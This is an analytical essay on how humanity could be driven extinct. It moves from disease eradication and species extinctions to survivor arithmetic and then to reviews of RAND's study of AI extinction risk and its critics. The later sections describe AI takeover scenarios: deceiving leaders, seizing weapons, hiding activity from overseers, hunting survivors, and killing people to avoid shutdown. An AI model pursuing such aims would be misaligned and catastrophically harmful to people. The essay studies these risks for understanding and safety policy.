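Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. Nearly everyone who caught it had an obvious rash, the virus had no animal reservoir, and survivors were immune for life. One dose of a cheap vaccine gave years of protection, and workers could stop an outbreak by finding each patient and vaccinating the people around them. Even so, the virus exists today because laboratories in the United States and Russia have kept samples.

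Polio has been much harder. There were an estimated 350,000 cases in 1988, when governments set out to eradicate it by 2000. The campaign cut cases from the wild virus to six in 2021, but there were 99 in 2024, all in Pakistan and Afghanistan. The campaign's budget for 2022 to 2026 was $4.8 billion, close to $1 billion a year, or about $10 million for each wild case in 2024. That overstates the cost of a case, since the money also protects children in countries where the wild virus no longer spreads and pays for fighting outbreaks started by weakened vaccine strains. But the disease would come back if the campaign stopped spending.

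Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread through a whole district before a doctor sees a case. The virus can't plan, but it has lasted longest where fighting keeps health workers out or where parents who distrust the vaccination campaign refuse the vaccine.

Campaigns against invasive animals are a closer comparison because the targets can run and hide. Over the past century or so, conservationists have made about 1,550 attempts to remove invasive vertebrates from nearly 1,000 islands, and about 88% succeeded. On Santiago, in the Galápagos, hunters with dogs and helicopters removed more than 79,000 goats in under five years for about $6.1 million. Removing the last 1,000 cost $2 million of that, or $2,000 per goat, compared with about $50 for each of the others. The team then spent nearly half a million dollars more to confirm that none were left.

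A single animal can be hard to catch. In 2004, researchers in New Zealand released one radio-collared rat on an uninhabited island of about 10 hectares to see how long it would take to recapture it. The rat avoided their traps, bait and dogs for ten weeks, then swam 400 metres to another island. They caught it there after 18 weeks.

Planners generally require that an eradication campaign be able to put every animal at risk, remove animals faster than they breed, and keep new ones from arriving. If the target were all of humanity, nobody would be left elsewhere to arrive, and people breed far more slowly than goats or rats, so nearly all the difficulty would lie in reaching everyone.

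Killing the last members of a population is still possible as costs rise. An actor who only wanted fewer goats would have stopped well before paying $2,000 to kill one, but the Santiago team paid it because a few survivors could have rebuilt the herd. An AI that controlled a whole economy might find such costs trivial, but it would still need a reason to pay them. This supports the RAND researchers' view that extinction would require an actor who seeks it, at least when the survivors are beyond the reach of whatever killed everyone else.

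### How far humans resemble the species they ended

Humans should be harder to eliminate than the typical extinct species. Islands make up 6.7% of the Earth's land but account for about 70% of documented extinctions since 1500, according to *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*. Rats from a single ship can wipe out a bird species that lives on only one island. People live on every continent and on thousands of islands, so almost any local disaster will miss most of them.

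Large numbers are less reassuring, since the passenger pigeon went from billions to none in about a century. Intelligence is probably the more important difference between people and these animals. People can work out why others are dying and warn their neighbours, which no moa did. They can also store food, move away, keep quiet, build shelters and fight back. The Santiago team found many of the last goat herds by tracking goats fitted with radio collars, and the other goats could not tell that hunters were following the collars.

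People who worry about AI reverse the same comparison and put humans in the animals' place. The moa, the great auk and the thylacine were not stupid by animal standards, but they faced a competitor that could do things they could not anticipate. If an AI were as far beyond us as we are beyond goats, our plans for hiding might look to it much as a goat's do to us. The smallpox and polio campaigns are little guide to this danger, because people were cleverer than the viruses and still found eradication difficult.

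The comparison shows what could happen if such a gap in ability existed, but not whether it will exist. A modest advantage may not be enough to cause extinction. Neanderthals are the best example of a clever, widespread species that met a rival. They made tools, hunted in groups and lived from Iberia to Siberia, but disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading into Europe. Researchers still disagree about how much modern humans were responsible. Neanderthal groups were small, the climate was unstable, and the two populations interbred, so most people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA.

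A difference in foresight also weakens the comparison on intention. The moa hunters could not count the birds that remained across New Zealand, so they probably did not know they were ending a species until it was too late. A highly capable AI could count people and would probably foresee their extinction. This foresight would not change what an indifferent AI did, but an AI that gave human survival even a little weight could stop in time, as people have sometimes done for other species. Stolte reports that Wiens credits conservation work as one reason extinction rates have fallen in several groups.

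### The selection problem

Recorded extinctions show what extinct species had in common, but not how often similar species survived the same treatment, and studying more extinctions won't fix this. People hunted many other animals as hard as they hunted the great auk, and most of those animals still exist. The better figure for the overall risk is the 0.6% of assessed species that have died out since 1500, but even that combines species people nearly destroyed with others they barely affected.

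The start date of the IUCN's count also matters. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* reports that at least 351 mammal species were lost in the past 126,000 years, and only 80 of them are known from historical reports since 1500. Many of the most vulnerable species therefore disappeared before the IUCN's count begins, and the species it covers may be the hardier ones. People did not cause all the earlier losses, though.

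The list is also not a fair sample of life. The IUCN has assessed only about 7.5% of known plants and animals (Butler Nature, *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on earth*, 2025), and island species dominate the list. Wiens and Saban found that 76% of the extinct genera (groups of closely related species) lived only on islands, compared with about 20% of all plant and animal species, and they warn against extending the pattern to the mainland without good reason. Past extinctions are weak predictors of which animals and plants are in danger today, so they are likely to be even weaker predictors for humans, who build cities.

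Fieldwork cannot fill one further gap in the record. Only a species that has survived can study its own past, so anyone studying human extinction would find that humans had survived so far, however dangerous that past had been. The record also contains no competitor as capable as humans except other humans.

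## How many people might survive, and whether they could recover

A cause that killed 99.99% of the 8.3 billion people now alive would leave about 830,000, slightly fewer than live in Fiji. One that killed 99.9999% would leave 8,300. Each extra nine cuts the number of survivors by a factor of ten, and the expected number falls below one only at ten nines, or 99.99999999%. For comparison, smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught it.

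These percentages leave out where the survivors would be. If everyone on Earth faced the same 99.99% risk, a city of a million people would have about 100 survivors, while a village of 500 would have a 5% chance of having any. If the disaster instead killed everyone outside Fiji, about the same share of people would die, but the survivors would still have their farms, doctors and government.

According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if any survivors were unable to feed themselves or have children. Whether the last 830,000 people could cope depends on what happens to them over the following decades.

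### Why shared causes matter more than the death rate

Suppose the survivors live in 100 isolated groups, each with a 5% chance of lasting. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. On average, five groups would last.

If there is also a 10% chance that a single cause kills everyone in every group, the chance of extinction rises to about 10.5%, nearly all of it from that shared cause. With n groups that each have a chance p of lasting, and a chance c of a cause that kills them all, the chance of extinction is c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 groups, lowering p from 5% to 1% would still leave the chance of extinction at about 10%, while halving c would cut it to about 5%.

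Average lethality matters again when there are few groups or each group is very unlikely to survive. If 100 groups each had a 1% chance of surviving, they would all die out 37% of the time, even without any shared cause.

Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in an essay funded by the Forethought Foundation, made the same kind of calculation for 800,000 survivors. If they lived in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same odds for each group, it would be 45%. The smaller groups appear safer because there are more of them and the calculation gives each the same odds as a larger group. Rodriguez thinks a group of 10,000 would have at most a 90% chance of dying out. At 90%, the chance of extinction falls from 45% to about 1 in 5,000.

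She also warns that these calculations understate the danger if the same threat could harm all the groups at once. Soot from burning cities, for example, could cool the whole planet, whereas a drought or an earthquake hits one region. Survivors everywhere might also distrust strangers after living through the same horror, so that groups all failed to cooperate at the same time.

Groups that live far apart can still die out from the same cause. About a thousand people spend the winter in Antarctica, at a few dozen research stations. A plague that broke out in the middle of winter might miss them all, but they all get their food and fuel from other continents. If the ships stopped coming, the stations would fail within a few years of one another.

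### Close calls in the human past

Geneticists can estimate the size of ancient populations from the DNA of living people, because a population that stays small for a long time loses genetic variety. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition*, Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 people. They concluded that our ancestors' breeding population had fallen to about 1,280 by around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for about 117,000 years. The total population would have been larger, since that figure leaves out anyone who did not breed, such as children.

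If this happened, a very small human population can last for nearly 5,000 generations, but one bad plague or drought could have wiped out our ancestors at any point in that time.

Other geneticists doubt that the bottleneck happened. Hu and colleagues' method relies on a tally of how many mutations appear in just one of the sampled genomes, how many in two, and so on. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya is likely a statistical artifact*, showed that a population history with only a mild decline produces almost the same tally as one with a severe crash. They then simulated data from the mild history and analysed it with three methods. Two roughly recovered the true history, but the one Hu and colleagues had used produced a sharp crash that was not in the simulated history.

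Deng and his co-authors also note that the original result showed the crash in the genomes of African populations but not in those of non-Africans. This is odd because the ancestors of the two groups separated less than 100,000 years ago, so both should carry traces of a crash 900,000 years ago.

*Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans During the Early to Middle Pleistocene Transition* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025) found that a model with the population crash fits the data worse than one without it. Fossils don't clearly support a worldwide crash either. Chris Stringer, who studies human origins, said in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* that he would expect a wider gap in the fossil record if the climate had turned so harsh everywhere.

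A crash could also have affected only some of our ancestors. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure shared by all modern humans* describes two ancestral populations that separated and later mixed. In this model, one population went through a sharp bottleneck after the split while the other still existed.

The next candidate is the eruption of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. It was the most severe eruption of the past two million years, and some researchers have argued that it nearly wiped out our species. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) reviews the evidence, most of which is against this claim. Some climate records from Africa show no severe volcanic winter, people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time.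 But those climate records average over decades, so they might not show a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery.

The Black Death is much better documented. It killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, but the survivors kept farming, trading and paying taxes. The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on Rodriguez's essay, notes that food production per survivor did not break down. This is good evidence that a society can lose half its members without collapsing. We can infer much less from it about a disaster that kills 99.99% of people, which would leave one survivor for every 5,000 left by a loss of half.

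### The background rate of natural extinction

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors used this fact to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. If the chance of extinction each year is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, our species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Using the two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% per century.

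The method covers every natural cause at once, including causes nobody has thought of. It assumes that the average risk has not risen since our ancestors' time.

The calculation must also account for selection bias, since only survivors can do it. If nature killed most species like ours within a few thousand years, the few that developed science would mostly have done so unusually fast, because the slower ones would have died first. Those few would have a short past, so our long one is evidence against such a high extinction rate. When the researchers modelled the development of science as a single lucky step, the bias changed their limits by less than a factor of two, however slow they made the step.

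The correction fails if science could not have arrived much sooner than it did. In that case, any species able to ask the question would have a long past, and we could learn nothing from the length of ours. The researchers find it implausible that science had to arrive so late, because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

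None of this limits the risk from things people have made. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious limit for all natural causes combined. The limits don't apply to AI either, because our ancestors never faced it.

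### Famine and islands

Researchers have modelled the effects of nuclear war on food supplies more thoroughly than those of any other human-made disaster. In 2022 Lili Xia and her colleagues combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate what would happen if burning cities filled the upper atmosphere with soot. They found that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through hunger, and leave well over a billion alive.

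The estimate assumes that countries stop trading food and that people do little to find new sources of it. It also depends on how much soot rises high enough to stay up for years, which is disputed. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that little of the soot got that high. Critics replied that the team had modelled a suburb with too little to burn.

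Survivors could also adapt by planting cold-tolerant crops in the tropics, where some would probably grow during a nuclear winter, according to another comment on Rodriguez's essay. But farmers mostly grow these crops far from the tropics, so someone would have to move the seed thousands of kilometres after trade had collapsed.

Islands could do better than most places because the sea moderates their climate and keeps people out. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 38 island countries as refuges from a long loss of sunlight, and Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu ranked highest. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* describes adding bunkers, long-term data storage and a base for a nuclear submarine to such an island.

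An island's advantages depend on the disaster. A country that can close its ports has a good defence against a plague, but New Zealand imports all its refined fuel, and during a global famine, millions of migrants might head for places that could still grow food. It helps humanity as a whole that these islands would fail for different reasons, such as a volcanic eruption in Iceland or a cyclone in Vanuatu, neither of which would hurt the other country.

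### How few people are enough

Estimates of the smallest viable human population range from under a hundred to tens of thousands, partly because researchers make different assumptions about what the group has to do.

| Estimate | Who uses it | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 | Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* | Founding groups of Polynesia and the Americas |
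| 100 | Hanson | People close together after society has collapsed |
| 100 to 1,000 | Rodriguez | Enough genetic variety to repopulate the Earth |
| A few thousand | Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* | Enough to revive the species eventually |
| 150 to 40,000 | Torres | Range of estimates for a viable human population |

Studies of starship crews show why answers to the same question can differ so much. The anthropologist John Moore estimated in 2002 that about 160 people would be enough to avoid inbreeding on a 200-year voyage where little went wrong. In 2014 another anthropologist, Cameron Smith, put the number between 14,000 and 44,000 because he wanted the crew to arrive with healthy genetic variety even if a disaster killed a large part of it on the way.

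A common rule in conservation is that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run, and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt over many generations. The effective size is usually much smaller than the number of living animals, because some never breed and others have far more young than average. A group of survivors might therefore need several thousand members to have an effective size of 500.

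A group that falls below one of these thresholds can still survive. Rodriguez points out that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from around 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their descendants have had higher rates of several genetic diseases. But those 350 people lived among much larger populations with farms and markets, while the last 350 people on Earth would have no neighbours to buy grain from after a bad harvest.

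Small groups that succeeded are also easier to notice than ones that failed. Fewer than 30 people, the mutineers of the *Bounty* and the Polynesians with them, settled Pitcairn Island in 1790. Within about ten years nearly all the men were dead, most of them murdered, but by 1856 the island had almost 200 inhabitants. The mutineers had found carvings and stone tools left by earlier Polynesian settlers, who had died out or sailed away. Nobody knows how many of those settlers there were. Even if 70 people were enough to found the population of Polynesia, we don't know how many other groups of that size landed somewhere and disappeared.

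### Whether civilisation's survivors would recover

Rodriguez considers three disasters that cause civilisation to collapse and asks whether extinction would follow within about a generation. The first kills half of humanity but leaves buildings, roads and the climate intact, and she calls extinction "exceedingly unlikely". In the second, 90% of people die, much of the infrastructure is gone and the climate turns severe, and she thinks extinction is very unlikely. The third kills 99.99% of people in a war with nuclear and biological weapons, and she still thinks extinction is fairly unlikely. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000.

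She first argues that after a disaster that killed 99.99% of people, shops and warehouses would hold more food than the survivors could eat before it spoiled. They would have years to learn to farm, fish and hunt, and many would already know how, since one to two billion people live by subsistence farming today.

The history of exploration suggests that this learning is harder than it sounds. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic, where Inuit had hunted for millennia. The explorers Burke and Wills died in the Australian interior, although Aboriginal people knew how to prepare the plants that grew there. These men were fit and well supplied, but they lacked detailed local knowledge that takes generations to build. Most survivors of a global disaster would at least start in places they already knew.

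Next, the survivors would have to find one another. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have an area about the size of Oxfordshire to itself. They could light fires on hilltops, meet at rivers and in abandoned cities, and drive until the petrol went bad after about five years. Rodriguez thinks it extremely likely that at least some groups would grow well past 1,000. But she leaves seas and mountains out of her calculation and assumes that people want to meet. After a plague, they might avoid strangers for years.

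She says she spent only about an hour on whether the groups would be large enough and another hour on natural shocks, so the essay's conclusions are best treated as careful first guesses.

Shulman thinks she is too pessimistic about the milder disasters. If half of humanity died and the farms survived, there would be twice as much good farmland and stored food per person. Another commenter replied that people might refuse to go to work during a plague that deadly, and that soldiers could not replace them all. Desperate people might also hunt edible animals to extinction, which would leave the survivors worse off than prehistoric hunters. Others questioned her view that fighting would fade once there was enough food, since people also fight out of revenge or fear that their neighbours are about to attack.

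Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, starts instead with how often disasters of different sizes happen. For many kinds of disaster, the chance of an event that kills more than s people is roughly k/s^α, where k is a constant and α sets how quickly the chance falls as s grows. For wars, α is about 0.41, so a war ten times as deadly is about 39% as likely. Because likelihood falls more slowly than the death toll rises, most of the expected deaths come from the largest wars.

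No recorded war has killed most of humanity, so Hanson has to guess how deaths would rise in larger disasters. He gives two formulas. The first assumes that everybody has about the same resistance. The second assumes that some people are much harder to kill because of where they live, what they have stored or how healthy they are. A disaster just strong enough to kill everyone under the first formula kills only half of them under the second. To kill 99.99% under the second, it would have to be about 10,000 times as strong.

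For wars, the first formula gives roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that kills everyone. The second gives a 1 in 500,000 chance each year of an event that leaves fewer than 100 people, which Hanson counts as too few to recover. The 500-fold difference comes entirely from an assumption about how much people vary. If the higher figure had applied throughout 5,000 years of recorded history, humanity would have had less than a 1% chance of surviving until now, so it looks too high for the past. But people in earlier centuries had no weapons that could reach every continent, so we can't use that history to rule out the first formula for future wars.

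Hanson expects social collapse to kill most of the people who survive the initial disaster. A modern society needs electricity, water, transport and medicine, and a long failure in one can bring down the others. People also cooperate partly because they expect to need one another later. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one if it would save his life, and once people expect that of judges, they stop making anything that could be stolen.

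In his example, which he calls speculative, only one in fifty survivors of the disaster also survives the collapse. If that ratio held, 830,000 initial survivors would become about 16,600, which fits Rodriguez's guess of tens of thousands. With 5,000 initial survivors, 100 would remain, which is his threshold.

Hanson thinks that if at least 100 people remained close together, their descendants could return to today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. They would have to repeat most of human history, since 100 people cannot run a factory and may not even be able to farm. He suggests stocking refuges with hunter-gatherers, subsistence farmers and their tools, because machines would break and most books would be little practical use.

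On this timescale, humanity's recovery looks plausible, but that would be little comfort to anyone alive at the time of the disaster. Their grandchildren might live as foragers, and rebuilding civilisation could take as long as the time that has passed since the last ice age.

### Survivors with an enemy

All these estimates assume that the disaster eventually stops. A plague runs out of people to infect, and a nuclear winter ends when the skies clear, which Rodriguez expects to happen within ten years. She considers fighting among the survivors, but argues that they would be too scattered for any single attack to kill them all, and that anyone who used weapons of mass destruction would also risk their own lives.

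A capable AI that wanted everyone dead would not face the same limits. It might not need food or a stable climate, and it could keep searching for survivors. Suppose 1,000 groups were in hiding and each search had a 90% chance of finding and killing each remaining group. On average, about 100 groups would be left after the first search, ten after the second and one after the third. After five searches, the chance that any group was still alive would be about 1%. A single search would need a 99.93% chance of finding and killing each group to have even a 50% chance of killing them all.

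Searching repeatedly therefore matters more than the quality of any one search, unless some groups are somewhere the searcher can never look, in which case further searches would miss them too.

Shulman describes a similar danger when he writes that the risk of extinction from war lies mostly in future arsenals, including autonomous weapons that hunt down survivors, even in bunkers. A determined pursuer would be a shared cause in the earlier calculation, because groups on different continents no longer have independent fates if the same enemy is looking for all of them. The hilltop fires and radio calls that Rodriguez expects to bring survivors together could also help an enemy find them.

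## Scenario studies of how an AI might kill everyone

An AI that kept searching for survivors could kill the people left alive after a plague or a war, but it would first have to get into a position to do so. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines whether an AI could manage this. The three are researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy.

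Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explained in Scientific American that the team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The reasoning behind the hypothesis was that humans are too adaptable, numerous and scattered for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might use. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of society, or even the death of nearly everyone, as extinction.

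A hypothesis like this is much easier to refute than to confirm. One sound scenario would refute it, but even if the team found a flaw in each of three scenarios, a fourth might still work.

### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers looked at three ways AI might bring about a nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with false messages or false technical data, or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the roughly 12,000 warheads that nine countries own. There are too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires would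 produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

This verdict depends on today's weapons and safeguards. According to The Debrief, RAND researcher Geist told a panel that current arsenals probably could not cause human extinction, but that a country could plausibly build one that would "if it really wanted to". Gulf News notes that the RAND team thought AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict controls in the command systems, and that this might change if governments brought AI into the decision.

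The team was less sure about disease. Vermeer calls an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat, because people could probably design pathogens far deadlier than natural ones. In the full report, the researchers are more cautious, saying they could not determine whether the scenario presents a likely risk of extinction but could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, so the AI would have to reach them some other way.

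Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, was the most alarming scenario. The team thought ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles if necessary. But some greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide last for centuries or longer, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

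So the RAND team may have refuted its own hypothesis about human extinction, though perhaps not the part about AI. This case differs from the other two because a hot enough planet would kill people even in bunkers and on remote islands as their food ran out, without anyone having to find them. In the earlier survivor arithmetic, it is a shared cause that reaches every group.

The researchers also assessed each tool separately for their three verdicts, and they acknowledge that a capable enemy might combine several. No single method would then have to kill nearly everybody. The researchers also point out that a small group of survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable population survived at first.

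### Four requirements

The team concluded that an AI would need to meet four conditions to cause extinction. It would have to aim to do so. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping and hide its actions for long enough. Finally, it would have to keep running without human maintainers, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

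Vermeer writes that the project would fail if the AI lacked any one of these four. How much that lowers the risk depends on how closely the four are connected. If each had a one in three chance of arising and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 1 in 81. If the same advance in AI tended to produce all of them together, the chance could be close to one in three. An AI would probably need many of the same planning skills to seize a factory as to deceive its manager.

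An AI might also use one of the four to make up for a lack of another. If it had no robots, it could pay or trick people into doing physical work, and once it had many robots, it would have less need to persuade anyone.

The researchers' best-known conclusion is that extinction would be implausible in all three cases "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". Even then, the actor would face serious obstacles. Vermeer writes more bluntly that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

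The team argues that a war or a pandemic that nobody aimed at extinction would probably leave some people alive, and that someone would have to want the survivors dead to go after them. It also says that nobody could unintentionally carry out geoengineering on the scale needed for extinction, because that would require hiding the work from human observers.

This holds only while the observers can do something about what they see. Today the owner of a factory that released huge amounts of these gases would have to conceal them from inspectors and governments. But if AI systems ran the factories and no inspector could shut one down, they would have no need to hide the gases, and might let them escape simply because capturing them wasn't worth the money. RAND studied three tools in a world that humans still run, so its conclusion doesn't cover the possibility that extinction comes as a by-product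 of industrial growth in a world they no longer run.

Even within those limits, the conclusion does not require an AI that hates people. An AI that wanted to make paper clips, and killed everyone because people would otherwise switch it off, would be seeking extinction as a means. It would meet RAND's first requirement just as well as one that wanted extinction for its own sake. Vermeer also accepts that somebody could create an AI with all four capabilities unintentionally, so an AI could cause extinction deliberately even if the company that made it never intended that.

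### When the actor is a person

The actor in RAND's conclusion could also be human. According to Gulf News, people rather than an autonomous AI oversaw and carried out the attack in the report's pathogen scenario.

Very few people have ever wanted everyone dead. Researchers most often cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader preached a coming apocalypse. The cult had ample money and several trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed, and its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. Even this group expected its own members to survive the apocalypse. A government that used AI to destroy its enemies would also want its own citizens to survive, so if everyone died, that would be an unintended result of the war.

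A person who did want extinction would make some of the AI's work easier. They would supply the objective, could enter buildings and sign for deliveries, and might not need the AI to deceive anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki, in their October 2026 paper on how AI could eliminate humanity, point out that training an AI to follow instructions correctly does not protect against harmful instructions. They also warn against assuming that the AI would help such a person much. To measure that help, researchers would have to compare people who have AI assistance with similar people who use ordinary sources, and a better score on a written test would not prove that someone could do the work in a laboratory.

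According to Gulf News, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with research that could have made a virus more harmful. But such research can also have a medical purpose, and wanting a more dangerous virus is very different from wanting everyone dead.

A person trying to kill everyone would have the most difficulty at the end. They would probably die in the plague they released or in the collapse that followed, and they would have no way to find people on distant islands. To finish, they would need an AI that could keep working and maintain its own power supply after they died. Such an AI would already have most of what RAND thinks a misaligned AI would need. Such a person would therefore still need autonomous AI to kill everyone, but the objective could come from one malicious owner even if every developer had solved misalignment.

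### Taking control before killing anyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It mainly objects that RAND asked how an AI could kill everybody directly, even though people who seize power seldom begin by killing all their subjects.

The essay's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The bombing killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million, or roughly one in 8,000. The Observatory argues that once an AI had won control in this way, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It might not even need force, since it could shape what people believe or hire them with stolen money.

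The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look easier than it was. The German army had already been fighting its way across the country for four days, and the Dutch surrendered because they expected more bombing and could not stop the soldiers. An AI would need an equivalent of that army.

The occupation that followed, which the essay doesn't discuss, supports the Observatory's larger point. The Nazis used population records and the help of many Dutch officials to murder about three-quarters of the country's Jews. Controlling the country made killing on that scale far easier than it would have been from outside its borders. But thousands of people survived in hiding until Allied armies ended the occupation, even though the Nazis controlled the whole country and were hunting for them.

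In a comment below the Observatory essay, a defender of its argument replied that an AI that had taken control would not need to hurry. There would be no equivalent of the Allied armies coming to stop it, and it would probably keep control and could have billions of years to carry out its plans.

One reader objected that a rogue AI would still have only a limited set of tools, and that the natural first step in refuting RAND would be to describe a strategy that works. He also argued that losing control of the world to an AI would not make nuclear weapons any more capable of killing everyone, so the Observatory had changed the subject from extinction to conquest.

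This counter-reply is a fair complaint about the essay, which gives no worked example, but it is weaker against the idea itself. A ruler who controls everyone's food, medicine and movement does not need an exotic weapon, and people who depend on that ruler can hardly isolate themselves as they would in a pandemic. The takeover is the difficult step, and the Observatory admits that its account of it is speculative. It also writes that extinction would follow "if desired", which leaves open why an AI that had already taken over would want it.

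Two months after the extinction report, RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, in which Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) treat loss of control as a separate class of danger. They define it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They discuss how governments should respond to such an incident, but not whether it would kill everyone.

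The four requirements change a good deal depending on who is acting and who runs the world at the time.

| Requirement | An AI while people run the world | A person using AI | An AI that has taken over and has a robot workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective of extinction | The AI must have it | The person supplies it | Needed, unless people die as a by-product |
| Reach into physical systems | The AI must gain it | The person supplies some of it | The AI already has it |
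| Persuasion and deception | Needed for most of the plan | Needed less | Hardly needed |
| Survival without human maintainers | Needed before the end | Needed before the end | The AI already has it |

The Observatory and Vermeer also disagree about policy. Vermeer argues that people care too much about AI's benefits to give them up over a highly uncertain catastrophe, and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better monitoring of pandemics and research on AI safety. The Observatory calls this a "wait and see" approach and thinks it irresponsible. But Vermeer's first three measures would also help against a human attacker, so even people who think he has underestimated AI have good reason to support them.

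### Breaking the path to extinction into steps

Sienicki and Sienicki take a more abstract approach than RAND. They set out the steps that could lead from an AI failure to a permanent loss and ask what might interrupt each one, but they avoid describing any method of killing people. They call this a failure-mode analysis, after a method engineers use to work out how a machine might break. Unlike engineers, they don't score each failure, and they give no probability of extinction.

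In their main example, an AI causes some harmful effect in the real world, the effect spreads widely, and people fail to stop it, which leads to a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Humanity then fails to preserve or rebuild what it needs, and the loss becomes permanent. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. For instance, a failure of the banking system might show that trouble can spread between institutions, but it would not be evidence of whether farmers in the Andes would die.

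They are especially careful to distinguish disruption, collapse and extinction. An AI that could wreck the world's institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors. RAND's team reached the same conclusion in a different way.

The paper includes a simple formula that separates these claims. Let p be the chance of a global catastrophe involving AI, and Q the chance that humanity avoids any permanent loss if such a catastrophe happens. Let r be the chance of a permanent loss without such a catastrophe, for example through a gradual handover of power. The total chance of a permanent loss is then p(1 − Q) + r. The paper gives no figures, but if p were 10% and Q were 95%, for example, catastrophes would contribute half a percentage point to the total. The same formula works for extinction alone if Q and r refer only to extinction.

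It also shows how people could misread progress. Suppose there were ten equally likely catastrophes and humanity would survive nine of them, so that Q was 90%. If governments found a way to prevent eight of those nine, humanity would survive one of the two that remained. The world would be much safer and the chance of extinction would not have changed, but Q would fall to 50%, which looks like bad news.

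Sienicki and Sienicki disagree with the impression RAND leaves about intention, arguing that catastrophic risk does not require hostility or an explicit intention to harm. A badly specified goal, a careless organisation or a race between companies could each start a disaster. They also note that an AI would not have to keep running throughout, because one action might start a chain of failures that continued without it.

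The two positions conflict less than they seem to. An unintended chain of failures could plausibly cause a collapse, and RAND never denied that. RAND's claim is about the last survivors, who would be the least dependent on the failed power grids and supply chains. Sienicki and Sienicki do not describe an unintended process that would kill those people, and they acknowledge that they have no empirically validated chain leading to extinction.

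That openness is the paper's strength, but it also limits what we can learn from it. It describes particular events in so little detail that its claims would be hard to prove wrong. A reader who wants to know how AI could eliminate humanity will find a good list of what someone would have to show, but little idea of whether anyone could show it.

### How two stories deal with the last survivors

Written scenarios have the opposite problem, because their authors have to say what happens. The two most widely read are *AI 2027*, by Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both appeared in 2025.

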